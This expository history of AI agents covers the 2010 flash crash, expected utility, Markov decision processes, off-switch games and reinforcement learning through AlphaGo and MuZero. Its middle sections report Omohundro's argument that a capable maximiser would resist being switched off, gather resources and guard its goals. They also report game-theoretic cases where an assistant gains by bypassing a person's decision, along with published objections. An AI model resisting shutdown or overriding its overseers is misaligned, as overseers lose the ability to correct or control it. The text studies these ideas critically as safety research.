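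In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) describes markets that were nervous about bad economic news from Europe and short of buyers. A large investor then used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

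The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., according to official report figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that trading alone would have required the sale of more than 2,400 further contracts, about twelve times as many as the traders had absorbed.

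Other traders' programs bought the falling futures and sold shares, which spread the decline to the stock market. The report found that as buyers withdrew, some shares traded at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 down.

The exchange that ran the futures market disputed the official account, replying that the sale was legitimate hedging and made up less than 9% of the volume while it was under way. Chilton concluded in 2010 that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market through large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year.

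The trades show how programs that each follow their instructions can cause harm, even if the selling program mattered less than the regulators thought. A check on each program's own actions, like Weld and Etzioni's, would have had trouble detecting this danger because it assumes that nothing else is changing the world. A minimum price for the selling program's trades would have helped, but the program's owner would have had to foresee the need for one.

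An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and prices soon began to recover. The following month, the SEC approved a similar safeguard that stopped trading in a large stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It applied to every trader, so the exchanges didn't need to know which programs were trading or what their owners wanted.

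## Agents that maximise expected utility under uncertainty

Both STRIPS and the safety checks of Weld and Etzioni assumed a known starting state and predictable actions. From the late 1980s, many AI researchers built agents that did not need these assumptions. Such an agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and scores how good each possible outcome would be (its utility). It then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

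### Probabilities a computer can handle

AI researchers had long avoided probability because it seemed to require too many numbers, as the textbook chapter *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* explains. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a full account needs a probability for each one. MYCIN's certainty factors required only one number per rule, but combining them could count the same evidence twice.

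In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a book on a more compact method, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from those that directly influence it. Each variable has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of those variables' values. If no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it, twenty yes-or-no variables need at most 160 numbers.

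Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1% chance of happening on a given night, independently. Either one sets off a house's alarm, and nothing else does. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises to about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 1%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. A rule such as "if the alarm sounds, suspect a burglary" would still point to a burglary unless someone had written an exception for earthquakes.

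### Putting a number on outcomes

To choose an action, an agent also needs to know how much each outcome matters. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o that action a might lead to. In McCarthy's airport example, suppose catching the flight is worth 100. Driving costs 10 and gets the traveller there in time with probability 0.95, while a taxi costs 30 and succeeds with probability 0.99. Driving has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85, and the taxi has 0.99 × 100 − 30 = 69. If catching the flight is worth 1,000, the taxi has the higher expected utility, at 960 compared with 940 for driving.

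Maximising expected utility deals with Bar-Hillel's complaint that McCarthy's program would walk to the car without considering a taxi. It also eases the qualification problem, because the 5% chance that driving fails can cover everything that might stop the car. But somebody has to estimate that 5%, and an estimate that ignores flooded roads will be too low in a wet winter.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets these out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). They apply to lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached:

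- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same. The same goes for any other chance.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

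### Choosing step by step

The traveller makes one choice, but most agents make many, and each choice affects the next. The mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the standard model of such problems, the Markov decision process (MDP), in 1957. In an MDP, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a moves the agent from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a).

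The solution to a Markov decision process (MDP) is a policy that specifies an action for every state. A STRIPS plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so an action that goes wrong can make the rest of the plan fail unless a supervisor such as PLANEX intervenes. In an MDP, an action that goes wrong puts the agent in another state, for which the policy already specifies an action.

The value of a state, V\*(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it always chooses well. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of the values of the states that might come next:

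V\*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′)]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends after each step.

Suppose a robot is one step from its charger. Reaching the charger is worth 10, each attempt costs 1 and succeeds 90% of the time, and a failed attempt leaves the robot where it was. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, the value of its position satisfies V = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V), so V is about 7.8. For a larger problem, a program can set every value to zero, use these values to calculate the right-hand side of each state's equation, and repeat with the new values until they hardly change. But it has to go through the states one by one, and a world with 100 true-or-false facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

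An MDP also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues focused on agents that don't, such as a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. They modelled the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on it. The agent keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. A correct belief state contains all the information in the agent's history about the current state, so the policy can use it instead of the whole history.

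Researchers still use this framework. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe language-model agents as operating within a POMDP, although their formal definition includes no reward.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

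| Growls heard so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Average result of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| One on the left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two on the left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Two on the left, then one on the right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

After one growl on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again, with a reward of −1, is better. A second growl on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the right-hand door is now worth opening. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is accurate only 65% of the time, the agent needs a difference of five.

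Listening is one of the agent's available actions. The agent chooses it because the expected benefit of a better-informed choice later outweighs the penalty for listening, so the designers didn't have to tell it to gather information.

An agent that follows this policy still opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time. These errors result from numbers that people chose, not from a malfunction. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 10 instead of 100, opening a door after a single growl would be worth 7 on average, and the agent would have much less reason to check again.

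### Across the desert

DARPA had tried to build an autonomous vehicle in the 1980s under its Strategic Computing programme. In March 2004, it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Nobody won, and Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, getting stuck after 7.4 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second Grand Challenge in October 2005, when five of the 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, and all but one of the vehicles went further than Sandstorm had the year before.

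Stanley used lasers to measure the ground ahead, but small errors in its estimate of its tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. Its software modelled how those errors grew between readings and marked an obstacle only where a difference in height was probably real.

The race is good evidence that probabilistic methods can work with noisy sensors outdoors, whereas Shakey needed painted boxes and plain floor tiles. It is weaker evidence for planning by expected utility, because DARPA gave each team the route as a list of GPS points. Stanley mainly had to stay on course, steer around obstacles and choose a safe speed. The teams had also spent another year and a half building and testing their vehicles, which must explain part of the improvement.

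### From a goal to a score

STRIPS stopped planning once it could prove that a box would be in room R1. An agent with a reward function can also compare a quick delivery that scratches the floor with a slow one that doesn't. Weld and Etzioni's constraints handled such comparisons badly.

But the agent treats anything its reward function leaves out as worth nothing. If the function rewards speed and has no penalty for scratches, the agent will accept any amount of scratching to arrive a second earlier. A numerical reward is also harder to check than a readable STRIPS goal, since it isn't obvious whether −100 is the right penalty for a tiger.

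An agent may also have a score that it can always raise. A chess program built to win one game can stop once it has won, but one built to win as many games as possible can always use more time and more computers.

### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, considered what a much more capable maximiser would do. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even a system with a harmless goal could behave harmfully unless people designed it very carefully. The transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the argument in roughly these steps:

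1. An advanced AI system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however people built the system. It can also predict how its actions will affect itself.
2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. An advanced system will remove such faults and end up maximising expected utility.
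3. If somebody turns off a chess robot, it plays no more chess. Being turned off therefore scores very badly on the robot's own utility function.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy, and a goal such as winning at chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it harms in getting them.
5. The robot will therefore try to prevent people from turning it off, and it will try to acquire resources.

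Omohundro applied the same reasoning to the utility function itself. An agent that loves books has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it into one that burns them, because after the change it would work against the goal it has now. He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately add a taste for retaliation to its utility function to deter attackers.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but nobody has to program them in. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes them as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, although it had made some people in his lecture audiences furious.

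### Objections to the argument

Thornley rejects the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid wasting resources. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about waste or exploitation, and an agent can violate the completeness axiom without wasting resources or being exploited.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, but it still has no preference. It might then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If it knows which trades are coming and can think ahead,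 this rule never makes it act against its preferences.

This is a strong objection to the idea that every advanced AI system will become a maximiser. It applies less to the chess robot, which has a reason to resist being switched off if it has a goal, some ability to plan, and a plan that would fail if somebody switched it off. Incomplete preferences might still help in practice, since an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down would lack that reason.

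In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow questions a different step, arguing that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI system whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

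Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, it would be as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more options, or a series of decisions, he finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, although keeping choices open may sometimes require them. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

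Choosing desires at random, as Gallow does, makes the question precise, but nobody will choose an AI system's goals that way. People will want some systems to run companies or do research for years, and staying switched on and having money help with most such goals. They will also want systems for small tasks, such as fetching milk. How far Omohundro's conclusion applies depends on which goals people give these systems and what the systems could gain by resisting.

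*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds some truth in the argument but doubts how much it can predict, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all, which contradicts both Omohundro and Gallow.

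### The Off-Switch Game

Omohundro's chess robot is certain what it should maximise. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which has a utility of 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

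Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, later gave an example, which *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no, and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

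Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for their decision, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. Such a person switches the robot off only when the action would have been a mistake, so accepting shutdown serves the robot's own goal. This works only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about whether the action is good. If it treats being switched off as a random event, it gains nothing by waiting.

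People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. The worse a person's judgement, the more uncertain the robot has to be before it makes sense to wait for their decision. A robot that is completely certain will wait only for somebody who never chooses wrongly. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at proposing useful actions.

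Neth shows that small changes to the assumptions can overturn the result. Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she really wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

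Even if Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer, this is reassuring only if Rob's initial probabilities are sensible. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, but Neth points out that they now have to specify sensible probabilities about what people want, which may be just as hard.

The proof also assumes the robot is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of difficult problems that includes finding a travelling salesperson's shortest route, so real systems will often have to approximate. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

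Even a person who never makes a mistake may know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version the computer has. All four combinations are equally likely:

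| User's system | Result of running old code | Result of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to say yes only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about new code, which could crash the computer. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

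Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the user more information made the assistant ask less often. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages could also have this effect. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the user without any loss. Reporting everything is easy when the assistant has observed only the version of some code, but much harder when it has read thousands of documents and the user has a minute to decide.

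## Agents that learn from reward, from checkers to Atari and Go

An agent that solves the Bellman equation has to know in advance how likely each outcome is and how much reward it brings. For most problems, nobody can supply those numbers. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. People can train it on a task without knowing how to do the task themselves, but they still have to decide what earns the reward.

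### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built the first well-known program of this kind in the 1950s. It looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. As Samuel (1959) explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, the score was a weighted sum:

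score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as how freely the program's pieces can move compared with the opponent's, and each w is that feature's weight, which the program had to learn. Samuel wrote 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, along with a fixed term for being ahead in pieces.

The result of a game was a poor guide, because each side made about 34 moves and the result didn't show which were good. Samuel relied instead on look-ahead, since a score based on looking several moves ahead should be more accurate than one based only on the current board. The program saved its score for the current position, made its move, and at its next turn compared the saved score with a new one based on look-ahead. If the saved score was 4 and the new one was 10, the first had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour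 deserved more weight.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and then copied Alpha's if Alpha won. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments could no longer improve its play.

Samuel called the program's play in its first seven games extremely poor. By the twenty-first game, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the twenty-eighth it was a better-than-average player. It still couldn't win an endgame with two kings against one. Another version, which memorised positions instead of adjusting weights, had nearly the opposite strengths. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played good openings and decent endgames but was weak in the middle game.

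Samuel fixed the scoring term that favored having more pieces, rather than letting the program learn it. He wrote that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers better and better. In a footnote, he described a subtler failure that the fixed term also prevented. A program that only tries to make its earlier and later scores agree can succeed perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

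Publicity soon exaggerated the program's strength. In 1962, it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built a much stronger checkers program, found that Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship and had lost from a drawn position through one bad move. His account is reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. In a 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress*, Samuel acknowledged that it still couldn't outplay masters. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why his proposal for checkers research had failed, the official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game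 thirty years ago?"

### Learning from the next prediction

Samuel's method worked fairly well, but for decades nobody had a theory of why. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) described the principle in general terms, independent of checkers. In temporal-difference learning, a program corrects each prediction using the next prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome.

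In Sutton's example, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method waits until Saturday to correct both. A temporal-difference method raises its estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. If it moves a tenth of the way toward Tuesday's forecast, the new estimate is 50 + 0.1 × (75 − 50) = 52.5%.

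This saves memory, and Sutton argued that it also makes better use of experience. If a game reaches an unfamiliar position, moves on to one that usually loses, and then ends in a lucky win, a method that learns only from results will treat the unfamiliar position as good. A temporal-difference method will rate it lower because it led to a position that had usually lost in many earlier games.

Knowing how good each state is doesn't tell an agent what to do unless it also knows which action leads to which state. A checkers program can work this out from the rules, but a robot in a strange building can't. Christopher Watkins's answer was Q-learning, which Royal Holloway, the London college where Watkins became a professor, traces to a 1989 PhD thesis called "Learning from Delayed Rewards". The agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is the total reward it expects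 if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards discounted. After each step, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, γ is the discount factor, and α is the step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose a robot values turning left at a certain junction at 2. It turns left, receives a reward of 1, and arrives at a place where its best action has a value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, this experience gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for turning left. With a step size of 0.1, the updated value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35. The robot changes the value only a little because the reward may have been a fluke. If turning left keeps working out this well, the value will approach 5.5.

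An agent doesn't need to be told a building's layout to learn its way down a long corridor where the only reward is at the end. Its first success raises the value it assigns to the last step. The next trip can then raise the value of the step before that, and so on back to the entrance.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these values converge to the correct ones in any finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards, provided that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent tries every action in every state without limit. The agent must therefore keep repeating actions that have gone badly, which is harmless in a simulation but can cause harm on a road. The proof also assumes a table with a separate value for every state and action. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge when the values are stored in other ways, and a table is impractical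 for backgammon, which has more than 10²⁰ positions.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, replaced the table with a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and converts the total to a number within a fixed range. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that received a backgammon position and estimated each side's chances of a normal win and of a double win.

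The network chose the moves for both sides, always taking the one with the best estimate. After each move, the learning rule changed the weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, with smaller corrections for earlier estimates. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate. The weights started out random, so the early play was random too, and the first games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

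In the first experiments, the network's input was only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games and used features Tesauro had designed by hand. Tesauro then added those features to the self-taught network to produce TD-Gammon. The versions that played the experts had this human help, though people sometimes describe the program as having learned everything from scratch.

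| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Forty games are too few to distinguish skill from lucky dice rolls, but Robertie and Kit Woolsey, another leading player, also analysed the program's moves. Woolsey thought its judgement of vague positions was "far better than mine", though people could still beat it in endings that required exact calculation.

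TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, experts had responded to certain opening rolls by moving a single checker to a spot where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few players tried it successfully, and the old move almost vanished from tournaments. Some of the evidence was circular, because TD-Gammon analysed each position by playing thousands of games against itself, but the tournament results were a more independent test.

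Tesauro gave several reasons for the program's success, and some of them didn't apply to other games. The dice forced the network into a wide variety of positions, whereas a program that teaches itself a game without chance can settle into a narrow style that works only against itself. Simple ideas such as "exposed checkers are bad" were also a good starting point in backgammon. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it, so Tesauro expected the method to have more trouble there.

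### Atari games from the screen

In 2013, DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following year, combined Q-learning with a much larger neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Wierstra, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2013) describes the result as the first deep learning model to learn control policies directly from raw sensory input. DeepMind tested it on seven video games and published results for 49 in 2015.

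The Deep Q-Network (DQN) received the last four frames from the screen, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. It had no built-in information about the objects in a game, such as whether there was a ball or which pixels showed it. Its first layers detected local patterns such as edges and small shapes, and its last layer gave a Q value for each joystick action. The agent usually took the action with the highest value but sometimes acted at random to explore.

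Two problems had made such training unstable. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, while most deep learning methods assume that examples are independent. A network that trains for a minute on the left side of the screen may also lose what it learned about the right. DQN addressed both problems with experience replay, which stored about a million recent steps, each with the screen, action, reward and next screen, and trained the network on random samples of them.

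The other problem is that a Q-learning update moves a value toward a target that includes the network's own estimate for the next state. A weight change that raises one value tends to raise the values of similar screens too, including the one in the target, so the estimate and the target can keep pushing each other up. DQN calculated the targets with a second network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a frozen copy that the program updated only periodically, so the target stayed fixed between updates.

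Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that disabling replay caused "a severe deterioration in performance". In DeepMind's tests on Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle and ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the average score was about 317 with both replay and the target network, 241 with replay alone, 10 with the target network alone and 3 with neither.

The researchers compared DQN with a professional games tester who had about two hours' practice on each game. On their scale, random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. In Breakout, random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN scored (401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. DQN reached at least 75% in 29 of the 49 games and beat the best earlier learning methods in 43.

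| Game | DQN's score (tester = 100%) |
|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1,327% |
| Pong | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 121% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13% |
| Private Eye | 2% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% |

DQN did best when points came quickly and good reflexes were enough. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never does all this. If every reward so far and every stored value is zero, the Q-learning formula gives zero again, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

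In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball bounced around and destroyed many bricks. Good human players know this trick, but nobody had programmed it into DQN. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious trained a later learning agent on Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen. The change would hardly trouble a person, but the agent's score collapsed. This suggests that DQN had no general idea of walls and tunnels.

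### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

Go was harder because a typical position allows about 250 moves and there is no simple way to score a board. Counting pieces, which had helped Samuel's program, is nearly useless while most of the territory is still contested. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and experts expected grandmaster play to be at least ten years away.

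DeepMind's AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to evaluate positions. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions in online games, reaching 57% accuracy. DeepMind then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The adjusted copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

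The value network learned to predict the winner from a single position. When DeepMind trained it on every position from a set of games, it partly memorised the games, because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. DQN had a similar problem with consecutive frames. To prevent the memorisation, the team generated 30 million new self-play games and took one position from each.

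During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. It repeatedly followed a line of play from the current position, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines tried so far through that move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the sum of n over all moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

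Suppose c is 1 and there are only two moves. The policy network gave the first a probability of 0.75, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average of 0.50. The network gave the second 0.25, and the search has tried it 20 times with an average of 0.49. The first move scores 0.50 + 0.75 × 10 ÷ 81, or about 0.59, and the second scores 0.49 + 0.25 × 10 ÷ 21, or about 0.61. The search tries the second move next because it has tried it less often, even though that move's average is slightly lower.

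At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game simulated to the finish, then used the average to update its estimate of every move along the line. When its time was up, it played the move it had tried most often. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one from self-play. DeepMind thought this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

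In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and won 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators first thought it was a mistake. The policy network had estimated the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000. The exploration term therefore added little to the move's score, and AlphaGo must have chosen it because the lines that began with it kept turning out well in the search. The move proved valuable later in the game, and professionals came to admire it.

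In the fourth game, Lee played an equally surprising 78th move. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, its estimate of its winning chances fell only about eight moves later. By then, it was losing. The people running the match could read the estimate at every move, but they could not tell from it when it was wrong. In 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

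### Removing the human games, and then the rules

DeepMind's next three programs needed progressively less from people:

| Program | What it no longer needed | What people still supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, most hand-designed inputs, and quick simulated games | The rules of Go | Beat the version that had played Lee by 100–0 after three days of training |
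| AlphaZero (2017) | Methods specific to Go, such as rotating the board to get extra examples | The rules of each game | Won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against the chess program Stockfish |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when searching ahead | The legal moves in the current position, and the rewards | Matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games |

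AlphaGo Zero started with random play and a single network that both suggested moves and predicted the winner. For each move, it ran 1,600 search simulations and ranked the options by how often it had tried them, which gave a better ranking than the network's first guess. The network then trained to match the search's ranking and to predict who would actually win. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples. Samuel's program had similarly corrected its immediate score using one from look-ahead. AlphaGo Zero also added random noise to its choices in training, which addressed Tesauro's worry about games without dice.

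After training, AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting human professionals' moves than a network trained on human games, but much better at winning. During training it rediscovered many standard sequences of moves, then replaced some of them with others. At least in Go, learning from human games had been a useful way to start but had also limited how well programs played.

In its first 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, but chess programmers complained that Stockfish had played without its library of openings and with awkward time limits. The 1,000-game match in the table used conditions closer to computer chess tournaments, and AlphaZero still won clearly. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

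MuZero no longer needed a simulator of the game to plan. It converted the current position into a list of numbers and learned to predict how those numbers would change after each action. The numbers only had to be good enough to predict rewards, good moves and the eventual result, so they didn't have to describe the board. STRIPS also planned with an internal model, but people had written that model and could check it for errors such as a box in the wrong room, which nobody could do with MuZero's model.

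Some human knowledge remained after the human games and rules were removed. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in the tree search, and MuZero kept it. MuZero's Atari record was an average over all the games, and even with search it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge.

Video games that hide information and involve controlling many units at once required different methods. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, above 99.8% of ranked players. It began by imitating human games and then trained against other agents, some of which were trained to find its weaknesses. The same year, OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the world champions at Dota 2 by two games to none, although the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. It then played the public online and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

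### Behaviour that nobody wrote

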